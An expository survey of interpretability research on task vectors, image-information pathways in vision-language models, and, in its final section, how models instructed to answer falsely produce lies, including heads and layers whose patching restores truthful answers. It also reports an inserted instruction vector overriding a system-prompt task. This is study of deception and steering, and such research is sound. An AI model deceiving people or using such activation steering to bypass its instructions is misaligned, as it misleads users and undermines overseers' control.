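The researchers combine the outputs of heads from several layers into one vector and add it at a single layer, so the layer where it works best doesn't show where the model represents the instruction. The best layer also depends on what else they add. In the base Llama-3.1-8B, the instruction-based vector works best at layer 15 when added alone. When the example-based vector is also added at layer 10, the best layer for the instruction-based vector is 8, the lowest they tried in the combined search.

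There may also be better vectors than the ones this method finds. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) argues that extraction depends on the quality of the model's representations, and instead directly trains a vector that makes the model perform the task. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. An instruction provides no examples to combine, so if this is right, the model must form its vector for an instruction in some other way.

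### Heads whose output names the task

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found much more overlap between instructions and examples. They applied the model's final readout to the output of each attention head and looked for words that describe the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, one head in layer 16 gives "cities" both for "The capital city of Japan is" and for "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". The second prompt doesn't contain the word "city", so the head isn't just copying it.

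Across 17 tasks, instructions and examples shared an average of 73% of these "lexical task heads". The criterion is loose, because a head qualifies if one of its ten highest-scoring words describes the task in at least 10% of the prompts. A patching test gives stronger evidence. The researchers took the heads' average outputs from one kind of prompt, scaled them up and inserted them into a prompt containing only "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from examples had similar effects, while outputs from questions about Japan's currency didn't produce the capital.

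Davidson and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found only four shared heads out of 20. Both results can be right because the studies select heads differently. Davidson and colleagues choose one set for all tasks, based on the heads' effect on the answer, while Yang and colleagues choose a separate set for each task, based on the words in the heads' output. Yang and colleagues don't claim that their heads replace function vectors. Activating these heads recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, so in some tasks most of the effect must come from other sources.

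The strength of these heads' output also helps explain why two prompts for the same task can give different answers. The output was stronger in prompts that the model answered correctly, and scaling it up corrected some wrong answers. Examples can suggest the wrong task. When one example paired the missile Hwasong-6 with North Korea, the model gave "America" instead of "Dodge" as the maker of the Bluesmobile, a car from a film. Heads for the product's country became more active, and heads for its producer became less active. An instruction to name the producer would avoid this ambiguity.

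### The same task in another format

Even two sets of examples of the same concept can produce very different function vectors. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared the vectors from open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in another language and multiple-choice examples in English. It tested seven concepts, such as antonyms, in Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. For the same concept, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal. Low similarity between the vectors from an instruction and from examples could therefore be partly due to prompt format.

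The researchers also looked for heads whose outputs are similar for the same concept, regardless of format. They add up these heads' outputs to get what they call a concept vector. These heads are in similar layers to the function-vector heads, but the top 20 heads of each kind have at most four in common in any of the models.

To compare the vectors, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-70B prompts that mixed antonyms with English-to-French translations and ended with the word "salty". Without intervention, the model gave the start of a French word a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. The table shows which continuation gained the most probability, and how many percentage points it gained, when they added an antonym vector from each format.

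| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French examples | "su", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple-choice examples | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vectors carried over the language or layout of their source, while the concept vectors led to "sweet" each time. But concept vectors were generally weaker and had almost no effect on bare queries.

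These results show why the number of shared heads is a poor measure of shared information. When Opiełka and colleagues patched outputs from one format into another, they found the same function-vector heads again, although the vectors differed greatly between formats. The concept heads carry information about the same concepts but are mostly different from the function-vector heads. Instructions and examples could likewise provide the same task information through different heads, or different information through the same heads. The study didn't test instructions, so it leaves this question open.

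### From text to images

*Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2024) tests whether a task vector from text also works on pictures. It uses six tasks, including country-to-capital, in which a picture can replace the country's name. The researchers gave the model five text examples in one run, took the hidden state of the token just before an answer, and inserted it at the same layer and matching token in a run with only a picture.

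The table gives the average accuracy on picture queries. LLaVA-v1.5 has no results for image examples because it can't learn from several images in a prompt.

| Model | Text examples: in prompt | Text examples: vector | Image examples: in prompt | Image examples: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 18% | 32% | – | – |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 9% | 31% | 18% | 20% |
| Idefics2 | 18% | 51% | 43% | 31% |

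A vector from text examples worked better on average than putting text or image examples in the prompt. With text examples in the prompt, the models often described the picture or repeated the input. Replacing those examples with the vector also simplifies the prompt, which may explain some of its advantage. The result still shows that later layers can apply a task vector from text to a picture. On the country-to-capital task in Idefics2, however, image examples in the prompt did best, at 71%, compared with 61% for the text vector.

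Task vectors also transferred from a language model to the vision-language model built from it. The two models' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 for LLaVA-v1.5 and 0.89 for Idefics2, compared with 0.58 for mismatched pairs. Inserting the language model's vectors gave 37% and 52% accuracy on pictures, respectively, slightly more than inserting the vision-language models' own vectors. Training on images evidently preserved much of the task representation.

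In Idefics2, a vector from an instruction worked about as well on pictures as one from five text examples. Averaging the two improved on the example vector by 18%. This is better evidence that instructions and examples complement each other than the combined function vectors provide, because averaging doesn't enlarge the vector. Luo and colleagues suggest that the instruction defines the task in general terms and the examples clarify the form of the answer. Averaging could also help by reducing the influence of the particular examples chosen.

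An inserted instruction vector could override another task in the prompt. When the two tasks were conflicting questions about a picture's content, the model attempted the new task in 36% of cases with the vector, compared with 9% when the new instruction was in the system prompt. When the tasks asked for different kinds of invented names or titles, it attempted the new task in 65% of cases with the vector and 6% with the system prompt.

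These transfers could occur even if instructions and examples use separate heads. If one head adds the task information to the hidden state after an instruction and another adds it after examples, the resulting task vectors can still be similar. The results are also consistent with function vectors depending on format, because Luo and colleagues used the same question-and-answer template for text and image examples.

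Task vectors from text and images also develop similarly across the layers. Luo and colleagues applied Idefics2's final readout to the last token before the answer at each layer. In roughly the first half of the layers, the state decoded to the token itself, a colon. In the next 40% it decoded to words for the task, such as "headquarters" for country-to-capital, and in the last 10% it decoded to the answer. The readout is made for the last layer, so it may miss task information in earlier ones. Function vectors work when researchers add them a third of the way through the layers, before the readout can detect the task.

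## Tracing image information in vision-language models

A task vector can prompt a vision-language model to name a capital or count people, but the answer also depends on the picture. Information about the picture starts in the image tokens and has to reach the last input token. In the direct pathway, the last token attends to the image tokens. In the text-mediated pathway, the question's tokens first collect the information from the image tokens, and the last token then gets it from the question's tokens.

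The text-mediated pathway requires the question to come after the image. With causal attention, the image tokens then have the same hidden states for every question, so the question can only affect how later tokens collect and use the visual information.

### Two conflicting accounts

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, found evidence for the direct pathway in LLaVA-1.5. They wrote 100 questions about objects in photographs, such as "What is on the bed?", and started the model's answer with "It is a". When they replaced the object's image tokens and their immediate neighbours with an average token, 87% of the correct answers became wrong. Replacing 40 random image tokens changed none of them. Information about an object is therefore concentrated in the tokens for its part of the picture.

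They then used attention knockout to stop the last token from attending to the object's tokens and their neighbours. Relative accuracy, where 1 means no loss, stayed at 1.00 when they blocked layers 1–10 and fell to 0.82 when they blocked layers 15–24. They concluded that the last token reads the object directly from its image tokens in the middle to late layers. With all layers blocked, relative accuracy was still 0.67, so much of the information must be able to reach the answer another way. They did not test blocking the question's tokens from attending to the image.

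Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) ran that test in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* and reached the opposite conclusion. They tested four models from the LLaVA series on six types of question about photographs, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly. For each layer, they blocked a connection in a window of nine layers around it and measured the relative change in the answer's probability. For example, a fall from 0.80 to 0.56 is a change of −30%.

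In the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking the last token's attention to the image had almost no effect for five of the six types. Blocking its attention to the question in the middle layers lowered the probability by up to about 30%. Blocking the question's attention to the image caused the largest losses, which averaged about 60% in layers 0–4, with a further loss of about 21% around layer 10 for four of the six types.

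Blocking attention to image patches outside the objects named in the question caused most of the early loss, while blocking attention to the objects themselves caused most of the later loss. Zhang and colleagues infer that general information about the whole picture moves into the question's tokens first, followed by details of the relevant objects. The result passes to the last token in the middle layers.

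Measurements of the information available at each layer are compatible with these findings. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) finds that in LLaVA-1.5-7B, predictive information unique to the visual input declines across the layers, while information unique to language rises sharply in the late layers. These measurements alone don't show which tokens carry the information to the answer.

Both groups tested versions of LLaVA-1.5, so the choice of model can't fully explain the disagreement. Differences in how many layers they blocked and what questions they asked also matter. When testing the direct pathway, Zhang and colleagues usually blocked nine layers at once and never more than 15 of the 40, so information could pass through the other layers. In the experiment by Neo and colleagues, blocking the most damaging window of layers removed 18% of the correct answers, and blocking all layers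 removed 33%. Neo and colleagues asked the model to name an object, while three of the six question types used by Zhang and colleagues include the possible answers, as in "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?"

### Swapping the image but keeping the question

Salazar and colleagues tested whether the task itself determines the pathway. They used three tasks:

| Task | Question | Synthetic images | Natural images |
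|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | What is the shape of the object in the image? | 400 | 146 |
| Spatial relations | Where is the circle in relation to the square? | 400 | 1,846 |
| Localisation | Where is the circle in the image? | 400 | 3,407 |

The synthetic images show colored shapes on a white background. For recognition and localisation, one shape appears at the top, bottom, left or right. For relations, a second shape appears in the centre. The natural images come from existing datasets, and most of the recognition questions about them ask what a person is holding.

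The main experiments use activation patching in Qwen3-VL-4B. This method runs the model on two images with the same question but different correct answers, then inserts hidden states from one run into the other. For synthetic recognition, the two images differ only in shape, not in color or position. For natural relations and localisation, the second image is a mirror image of the first, which swaps "left" and "right". The analysis includes only pairs for which the model answers correctly on both images.

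At each layer, the researchers patch the image tokens, the question's tokens or the last token with states from a run on another image. They measure the effect with a restoration score, which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it makes the other image's answer as probable as in that image's own run. Suppose the model sees a circle and receives states from a run with a square, and the probability of "square" is 0.02 without the patch, 0.47 with it and 0.92 in the square's own run. The patch raises the probability by 0.45 out of a possible 0.90, so the score is 0.5. The researchers set scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 1 to 1.

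Comparing the effects of patching the three groups of tokens at each layer shows where the information that distinguishes the images is. If the question's tokens already contain all the image information needed for the answer, patching the image tokens no longer changes the answer, but patching the question's tokens does. If the last token gets this information directly from the image tokens, patching the question's tokens has little effect at any layer.

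### The pathway depends on the task

For recognition, patching the image tokens gave high restoration throughout the layers, while patching the question's tokens had no effect at any layer. The last token evidently gets the object's identity from the image tokens in the later layers, as Neo and colleagues concluded for LLaVA-1.5.

For spatial relations, the influence passed from one group of tokens to the next. Patching worked on the image tokens in the early layers, on the question's tokens in the intermediate layers, and on the last token after that. This is the text-mediated pathway that Zhang and colleagues described.

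The researchers also patched the question's tokens at all layers at once. The last token could then attend to image tokens that showed one answer and question tokens that carried another. The table shows which answer the model gave.

| Task | Images | Answer follows the question's tokens | Answer follows the image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Synthetic | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Recognition | Natural | 3.3% | 96.7% |
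| Spatial relations | Synthetic | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Spatial relations | Natural | 91.4% | 8.6% |
| Localisation | Synthetic | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Localisation | Natural | 89.9% | 10.1% |

Localisation uses the direct pathway for synthetic images and the text-mediated pathway for natural ones. Salazar and colleagues suggest that this is because natural scenes contain other objects, so the model may first have to find the one named in the question. The synthetic images show a single shape on a white background, so the model doesn't need to search.

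The two kinds of image differ in many other ways, but the synthetic data would allow a direct test. The images for the relations task already contain two shapes, so researchers could ask the localisation question about them. If the answers then followed the question's tokens, the second shape would be enough to change the pathway.

The pattern was similar in larger versions of the model. In synthetic relations, the answer followed the question's tokens in 79.5% of cases in Qwen3-VL-8B and in all cases in Qwen3-VL-32B. In synthetic recognition, it never did in either model. InternVL3.5-4B showed the same pattern, although its restoration scores were lower. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, localisation was text-mediated for synthetic images as well, so the switch between the two kinds of image doesn't occur in every model.

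None of the three tasks involves counting, so the results don't settle whether the counts in the COCO insertion examples came from the inserted state or from later attention to the image.

### Answer choices and wording

A small addition to the prompt can change the pathway even within a single task. The main experiments use open questions that end in "Answer with a single word". Another version lists the possible answers, such as "Answer only with circle, square, star, triangle". When the prompt listed the answers in the recognition task, patching the question's tokens restored much of the other answer across several layers, for both synthetic and natural images, but the same patching had no effect with open questions.

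Listing the answers in the prompt didn't make recognition noticeably easier or harder. Accuracy on synthetic recognition was 100% with or without the list, and accuracy on natural recognition was 97.9% without it and 100% with it. The list did not change the dominant pathway for relations or localisation.

One possible reason is that the model can compare the words in the list with the picture before it answers. The token for "square" comes after the image, so it can carry information about whether the picture contains a square. At the last token, the model can then choose among the listed words instead of identifying the shape from the image tokens. Researchers could test this by patching only the tokens in the list.

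The effect of answer choices also helps reconcile the two earlier studies. Half of Zhang and colleagues' question types name the possible answers. Another asks where an object is in a photograph, a type of question that Salazar and colleagues find to be text-mediated, and the remaining two require the model to consider two objects. Most of these questions should therefore favor the text-mediated pathway, while Neo and colleagues' open questions about single objects should favor the direct one.

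Rewording a question without changing the task made little difference. Salazar and colleagues tested alternatives such as "State the position of the circle relative to the square." Across the four wordings, the share of answers that followed the question's tokens ranged from 86.5% to 98.0% for synthetic relations and from 83.7% to 93.5% for natural localisation, and stayed at zero for synthetic recognition. The pathway also stayed the same when the researchers supplied the beginning of the answer, as in "The circle is located at the".

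### What a model uses, what suffices and what is necessary

A patch between two normal images, an image replaced with noise and an attention knockout test different properties of a pathway.

| Test | Change to the run | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Paired patching | The question's tokens receive states from a run on a different image | Whether the model uses those states when the image is also available |
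| Corrupted image | Noise replaces the image, and the question's tokens receive states from a normal run | Whether those states are sufficient for the answer |
| Attention knockout | One group of tokens can't attend to another | Whether that connection is necessary |

Suppose a model sees a circle, both its image tokens and its question tokens encode "circle", and its last token uses the question tokens only when the image tokens don't show a recognisable shape. If researchers patch the question tokens with states from a run on a square, the model still answers "circle" because it uses the image. If they replace the image with noise but keep the question tokens' states from the circle run, it also answers "circle" because those states are sufficient. If they block the last token's attention to the image, it still answers "circle" because the direct pathway from the image to the last token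 isn't necessary.

Qwen3-VL-4B behaves similarly in recognition. Patching the question tokens in the paired test didn't change its answers. But when the researchers replaced the image with random noise and inserted the question tokens' states from a normal run at all layers, the model was right in 100% of synthetic cases and 81.9% of natural ones. The question tokens therefore contain enough information to identify most objects, although the model doesn't normally rely on them for this task. For natural relations and localisation, accuracy in the noise test was about 95%.

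In synthetic localisation, accuracy with the noise image was 100%, but the restoration score was only 0.08. The two measures differ because accuracy for open questions compares only the valid answers (here "top", "bottom", "left" and "right"), while the restoration score uses the probability among all words. After the patch, the model's most probable word was "center" in 399 of 400 cases, but the correct direction still ranked highest among the four.

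This also limits how much can be concluded from the synthetic localisation result. Even with the original image and no patch, the model's most probable word was "center" in 184 of the 400 cases. In these cases, the analysis compares the probabilities of words the model would not have produced.

Paired patching can also miss the contribution of a weaker source, because it only shows which source determines the answer when the two conflict. Suppose the image tokens add 7 to the score of the shape they contain, and the question's tokens add 3. In a normal run with a circle, "circle" scores 10 and "square" scores 0. After the question's tokens receive the states for a square, "circle" scores 7 and "square" scores 3. If these are the only two words, "square" has a probability of 0.018, and the restoration score is also about 0.018. The patch seems to have almost no effect, even though the question's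 tokens supply 30% of the normal score.

### Blocking the pathways

Salazar and colleagues also blocked each connection at all layers of Qwen3-VL-4B. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Task | Images | Last token can't attend to image | Question can't attend to image | Last token can't attend to question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Synthetic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
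| Spatial relations | Synthetic | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Localisation | Synthetic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition | Natural | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Spatial relations | Natural | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Localisation | Natural | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

Blocking the direct pathway barely lowers accuracy in any task, even recognition, where paired patching shows that the model uses that pathway. Salazar and colleagues conclude that the text-mediated pathway takes over. The noise test supports this by showing that the question's tokens contain enough information for the text-mediated pathway to do so.

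This can happen without a special switching mechanism, because a knockout increases the remaining attention weights. If a head gives 20% of its attention to the image, 30% to the question and 50% to other tokens, blocking the image raises the question's share to 37.5%. Information from the question's tokens then has more weight and no longer competes with information from the image.

The reverse replacement is less complete. For natural relations, accuracy falls from 85.1% to 50.2% when the question's tokens can't attend to the image, compared with 26.4% when there is no usable image. The remaining connections therefore preserve about 40% of the improvement from the image for natural relations, and about 86% for synthetic relations.

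The small effect of blocking the last token's attention to the question is harder to explain. In natural relations, over 90% of answers follow the question's tokens in the paired test, yet this knockout lowers accuracy by only 1.5 points. Salazar and colleagues suggest that information may pass through special tokens, such as chat-format markers, which they did not block. The direct pathway could also compensate.

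The special tokens also complicate the other knockout, which blocks only the last token's attention to the image. Special tokens between the question and the last token can still attend to the image and pass information on, so some of the rerouting in recognition may go through them instead of the question. Researchers could distinguish the two routes by also blocking these tokens' attention to the image.

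The same uncertainty affects other knockout studies. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, which processes sound as well as images, *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) finds that accuracy falls sharply when the question's tokens can't attend to the audio and video in the middle layers. Blocking the last token's attention to the audio and video changes almost nothing. The paper takes this as confirmation that the information reaches the answer through the question. The results show that the model doesn't need the direct connection, but it could still use that connection when nothing is blocked.

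### A conflict between knockouts and patching

Patching and blocking attention can also disagree in the other direction, as they do for recognition in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Salazar and colleagues report broadly the same patching pattern for this model as for Qwen3-VL-4B, with a direct pathway for recognition. But when they stopped the question's tokens from attending to the image, accuracy on synthetic shapes fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no usable image. Blocking the direct pathway lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points.

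A possible explanation is that patching detects only information that differs between the two images. In the synthetic recognition pairs, each image contains one shape, with the same color and position in both. If the question's tokens collect general information, such as the presence of a single object, that information is the same in both runs, so a patch doesn't change it. A knockout removes it, and the model may fail without it even if it reads the shape directly from the image tokens.

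This would fit the early loss Zhang and colleagues found in the same family of models. That loss came mainly from parts of the picture outside the relevant objects. It would also mean the two pathways can work together, with general information passing through the question and the object's identity going straight to the last token. Pairs of images that also differ in their general content would help test this.

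### Self-repair in text-only models

Text-only language models can also compensate when researchers disable part of the network, which is called self-repair. Salazar and colleagues cite studies in which backup components partly replace the disabled ones, but the models still perform worse. They describe the rerouting in vision-language models as a stronger form of self-repair, because accuracy often stays nearly the same.

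The comparison is not exact, because studies of self-repair typically disable components such as attention heads, so other components have to make up for the lost computation. Blocking the attention between two groups of tokens leaves every head and MLP in place. If the question's tokens already contain the answer, the model loses access to only one of two copies of the information. The smaller loss could therefore come from the milder intervention, so it doesn't show that vision-language models repair themselves better than text-only ones.

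The pathway also matters when trying to improve a model. Salazar and colleagues note that some methods increase the last token's attention to the image, which affects only the direct pathway. For spatial relations, changing how information moves from the image to the question's tokens may be more effective.

### Stages in the processing of an image

Patching and knockouts show which tokens carry visual information. *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks* (Yu and Lee, 2025) instead uses probes to study how the last token's state changes with the prompt at each layer.

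They showed models photographs of dogs with the question "Does this image show an animal? The answer must be always yes or no." At every layer, they trained a linear probe to identify the breed from the last token's hidden state. The answer is "yes" for every breed, so the model doesn't need this information. They then tested the same probes on new photographs with three kinds of changed prompt:

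- The wording changes but the meaning stays the same, for example with "picture" instead of "image" or "feature" instead of "show".
- The question asks about a plane instead of an animal, so the correct answer becomes "no".
- The question stays the same but the model has to answer "1" or "0" instead of "yes" or "no".

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, changing the question's wording or meaning had little effect on probe accuracy in layers 1–4. Accuracy then became sensitive to wording, and replacing "show" with "feature" lowered it by about 40% at layer 13. From about layer 14, accuracy recovered for the reworded questions but remained low for the question about a plane. With the new answer format, accuracy rose from layer 12 to layer 15 and then fell again.

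Yu and Lee interpret these changes as four stages. Qwen2-VL-7B goes through the same stages at different layers:

| Stage | LLaVA-1.5-7B (32 layers) | Qwen2-VL-7B (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding: encoding the image | 1–4 | 1 |
| Lexical integration: combining the image with the wording | 5–11 | 2–10 |
| Semantic reasoning: reaching a decision | 12–15 | 10–20 |
| Answer preparation: putting the decision in the required format | 16–32 | 21–28 |

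The boundaries are approximate, and in places Yu and Lee extend lexical integration in LLaVA-1.5 to layer 13. In both models, this stage ends a little over a third of the way through the network. The models differ more in when answer preparation begins, which is about halfway through LLaVA-1.5 but after about 70% of the layers in Qwen2-VL.

LLaVA-Next-LLaMA-3-8B closely resembles LLaVA-1.5, with accuracy for the changed answer format peaking in layers 10–15. It uses more image tokens and different training data, but its language model has a similar architecture. Yu and Lee conclude that the language model's architecture determines how many layers each stage takes. A comparison of three models can't establish this, because Qwen2-VL also differs from the others in its training data, text tokenisation and image encoding.

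The names of the stages also go beyond what the probes measure. A fixed probe can fail even if the breeds remain just as easy to tell apart. Suppose one breed has the value −1 on some coordinate and another has +1, and the probe separates them at 0. If a new wording adds 3 to that coordinate in every state, the values become 2 and 4. The probe then classifies both as the second breed, although the distance between them hasn't changed.

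This kind of shift is likely because translation is the largest part of the change in vision-language models' tier profiles. The low accuracy in the middle layers may therefore reflect a change in what the wording adds to the state, while the model still represents the dogs in the same way. Retraining the probes on the new prompts, or subtracting each prompt's mean state, would show whether the representation of the dogs also changed.

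The results for the answer format are easier to interpret. A probe trained on prompts answered with "yes" works better at layer 15 than in later layers when tested on prompts answered with "1". This fits the idea that the states increasingly depend on the word the model is about to produce. Zhang and colleagues found a similar late change in the LLaVA models by applying the final readout to the last token at each layer. The answer first appeared in lowercase in the middle layers, and the capitalised form that the model produced became more probable in later layers.

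The early stage also shows that information can be present at the last token without affecting the answer. Yu and Lee find some visual information at the last token within the first few layers of LLaVA-1.5, but blocking that token's attention to the image in those layers had almost no effect in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The probe may detect details of the dog that the model never uses, since the question is only whether there is an animal.

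### A single token as the gateway

In most of the models discussed so far, developers connected a vision encoder to an existing language model. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) also examines native multimodal models, which learn from images and text from the start and can generate both. The researchers found that visual information in two such models, Chameleon and Emu3, passes largely through the end-of-image marker, a single token between the image and the text.

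One way to trace image information is to look for tokens that receive a lot of attention from the text and also contain information about the image. In Chameleon-7B, the image's last token gets 66% to 86% of this attention in the middle and final layers. But photographs with similar states at that token rarely show the same kind of animal, so the token seems to contain little information about what the image shows. The end-of-image marker gets less attention in these layers, but its states group the photographs by animal much better. A large attention weight is therefore not enough to show that a token supplies useful information.

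The researchers then blocked the text's attention either to the end-of-image marker or to all the image tokens before it. The scores are for answering questions about images (VQAv2) and describing photographs (MS-COCO).

| Model | VQAv2: normal | VQAv2: marker blocked | VQAv2: image tokens blocked | MS-COCO: normal | MS-COCO: marker blocked | MS-COCO: image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
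| Chameleon-7B | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

In Chameleon-7B, blocking the one marker does more damage than blocking all the image tokens. When the image tokens are blocked, the marker can still attend to the image and pass on what it has collected. Emu3 shows the same pattern for descriptions, but for questions, blocking the image tokens does more damage, so its gateway is less complete than Chameleon's.

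LLaVA-OneVision-7B works without the marker but fails when the text can't attend to the image tokens. This knockout blocks both the direct and text-mediated pathways, because the question and the last token both count as text. Neither pathway can then compensate for the other, unlike in the separate knockouts by Salazar and colleagues. The score of 0.00 on VQAv2 is lower than guessing should give, since the benchmark contains many yes-or-no questions. Blocking so much attention may therefore also disrupt the model's ability to produce a valid answer.

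Activation patching supports the same difference between the models. Serra and colleagues took the marker's state from a run with a picture of one animal and inserted it into a run with a picture of another, using the prompt "This animal is a". In about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3, the inserted animal became more probable than the one in the picture. The patches began to work about 30% of the way through the layers. Before that, the marker probably doesn't contain enough information about the inserted animal, and it can still receive information about the original one from the image tokens after the patch. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the same patch had no measurable effect.

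A gateway before the question also limits what an instruction can change. Causal attention makes the marker's state the same for "Are there people?" and "How many people?", so its summary of the picture can't depend on the question. The question can affect how later tokens use this summary, but it can't add details that the summary lacks. Those details can reach the answer only if text tokens also attend to the image tokens.

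Generating images is not enough to create a gateway. Janus and VILA-U, which were built on existing language models, can also generate images, but their visual information reaches the text through many image tokens. Serra and colleagues suggest that three features together produce the gateway: training from scratch on both kinds of data, generating images, and an image encoder that represents local detail more than meaning. The six models differ in too many ways to show how much each feature contributes.

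Further training can also remove the gateway. Fine-tuning a native model while blocking the text's attention to the marker taught it to pass visual information through other tokens, and its performance without the marker came close to normal. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same tasks left the model dependent on the marker.

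## A case study: instructions to answer falsely

Most of the instructions discussed so far change what the model must determine, such as whether a photograph contains people or how many. An instruction to answer falsely keeps the question the same but reverses the answer the model should give. For "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", the model should write "True" under an honest instruction and "False" under a deceptive one. Because the model must evaluate the same statement in both runs, the layers where the runs differ are easier to interpret. Researchers call the false answers lies, although the model is only following its prompt.

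### Restoring correct answers in LLaMA-2-70b

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) ran this test on LLaMA-2-70b-chat, which has 80 layers. They kept only statements that the 7-billion-parameter version classified correctly with high confidence, so that wrong answers would rarely be ordinary mistakes. When told to lie, the larger model tended to answer "False" whatever the statement. The researchers corrected this by starting its answer with words such as "The statement is definitely". Accuracy was then often above 95% under honest prompts and below 5% under the best lying prompts.

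The researchers trained probes to predict whether a statement was true from each attention head's output at the last token. Up to about layer 23, many probes trained under one instruction also worked under the other, with up to 90% accuracy. In later layers, accuracy fell as low as 10%, so some probes classified true statements as false and vice versa.

The researchers then copied head outputs from honest runs into lying runs at the last 25 tokens, five layers at a time. Patching layers 19–23, about a quarter of the way through the network, raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. Only 46 of the 320 heads in these layers lowered accuracy when left out of the patch. Patching just those 46 raised accuracy to 83%, perhaps because some of the other heads make the correct answer less likely. The reverse patch, from lying to honest runs, lowered accuracy from 96.2% to 19.5%.

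Campbell and colleagues chose the heads using 50 scientific statements and one pair of prompts. With the same prompts, between 40.2% and 72.1% of answers on five other topics were correct after patching. With a different lying prompt and opening phrase, at least 89% were correct on every topic.

The number of patched tokens made a large difference on the scientific statements:

| Tokens patched, counting from the end | Correct answers |
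|---|---|
| None | 4.4% |
| 1 | 8.8% |
| 5 or 10 | 35.2% |
| 15 | 70.4% |
| 20 | 81.1% |
| 25 | 83.0% |

Although the probes detect the reversal at the last token, patching that token alone hardly helps, probably because later layers can still attend to the unpatched tokens. The supplied opening phrase is about a dozen tokens long, so the rise between 10 and 15 patched tokens probably involves the phrase's first words and the markers that end the user's turn.

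### How the instruction reaches the answer

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie in response to open questions, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", and disabled parts of the network. Disabling the MLPs at the chat markers in the first 15 layers often made the model answer truthfully.

Attention knockouts suggest that the markers collect information about the subject ("Australia") around layer 10 and about words such as "lie" around layers 11–12, and that the result reaches the last token around layer 13. Most of these tests covered five layers at once, so the positions are approximate. As with the instruction onset, the key words have their main effect well before the output. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shows a similar pattern at later layers, roughly 13–23 of 28.

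Disabling 12 of Llama's 1,024 heads reduced lying to the model's ordinary error rate on questions it usually answers correctly. Huan and colleagues conclude that the markers have a special role in lying, because disabling components there has little effect on truthful answers. But the truthful prompts contain no comparable extra instruction, so the heads may help the model follow instructions in general. A better control would ask for Australia's largest city instead of its capital. That question also requires the model to combine the subject with a rule.

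### What sparse features add

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, compared honest, neutral and deceptive instructions. Their datasets include simple statements on six topics, versions with "not", "and" or "or", number comparisons and two noisier collections of general claims. They describe all the models they tested as readily following deceptive instructions, but their accuracy figures show large differences:

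| Model | Simple statements: neutral | Simple statements: deceptive | CounterFact claims: neutral | CounterFact claims: deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 10.3% | 74.9% | 36.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1% | 15.9% | 81.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98.2% | 60.2% | 88.6% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.6% | 78.6% | 63.2% | 66.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.0% | 92.2% | 74.5% | 72.7% |

Mistral-7B mostly kept answering correctly, so its hidden states under the deceptive prompt would be of little use for studying false answers. The layer-wise analysis covers only the 8-billion-parameter Llama and Gemma-2-9B, the two models that followed the instruction most often. Probes that predict the answer the instruction calls for were most accurate around layer 14 of 32 in Llama and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma.

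Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They averaged each feature over all the statements and compared the averages between instructions. In Llama, the honest and deceptive averages diverged sharply in layers 10–16, while the honest and neutral ones stayed close, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The pattern also appeared on the noisier claims, where a plot of the two main directions of variation did not separate true from false. A few features acted almost like switches, including one at layer 16 that was active almost only under the honest instruction.

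These averages combine true and false statements, which limits what they can show about how the model represents truth. If a deceptive instruction swapped the hidden states of true and false statements, the averages over a balanced dataset would stay the same. A feature that responds to the word "dishonest" would change its average even if the representation of truth did not change. The features are therefore better evidence of which layers the instruction affects at the last token than of how it affects the representation of truth. These layers fit those that Huan and colleagues found by intervening in the same model.

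### Is the truth reversed late or represented differently?

On the late-reversal reading, the model evaluates the statement in the same way under both instructions, keeps the result and reverses only the answer. On the changed-representation reading, the instruction alters how the model represents truth itself. The readings predict different results:

| Test | Late reversal | Changed representation |
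|---|---|---|
| Apply a truth probe from honest runs to lying runs, before the reversal | It works | It fails |
| Train one truth probe on both kinds of run, after the reversal | It works | It fails if no shared direction for truth remains |

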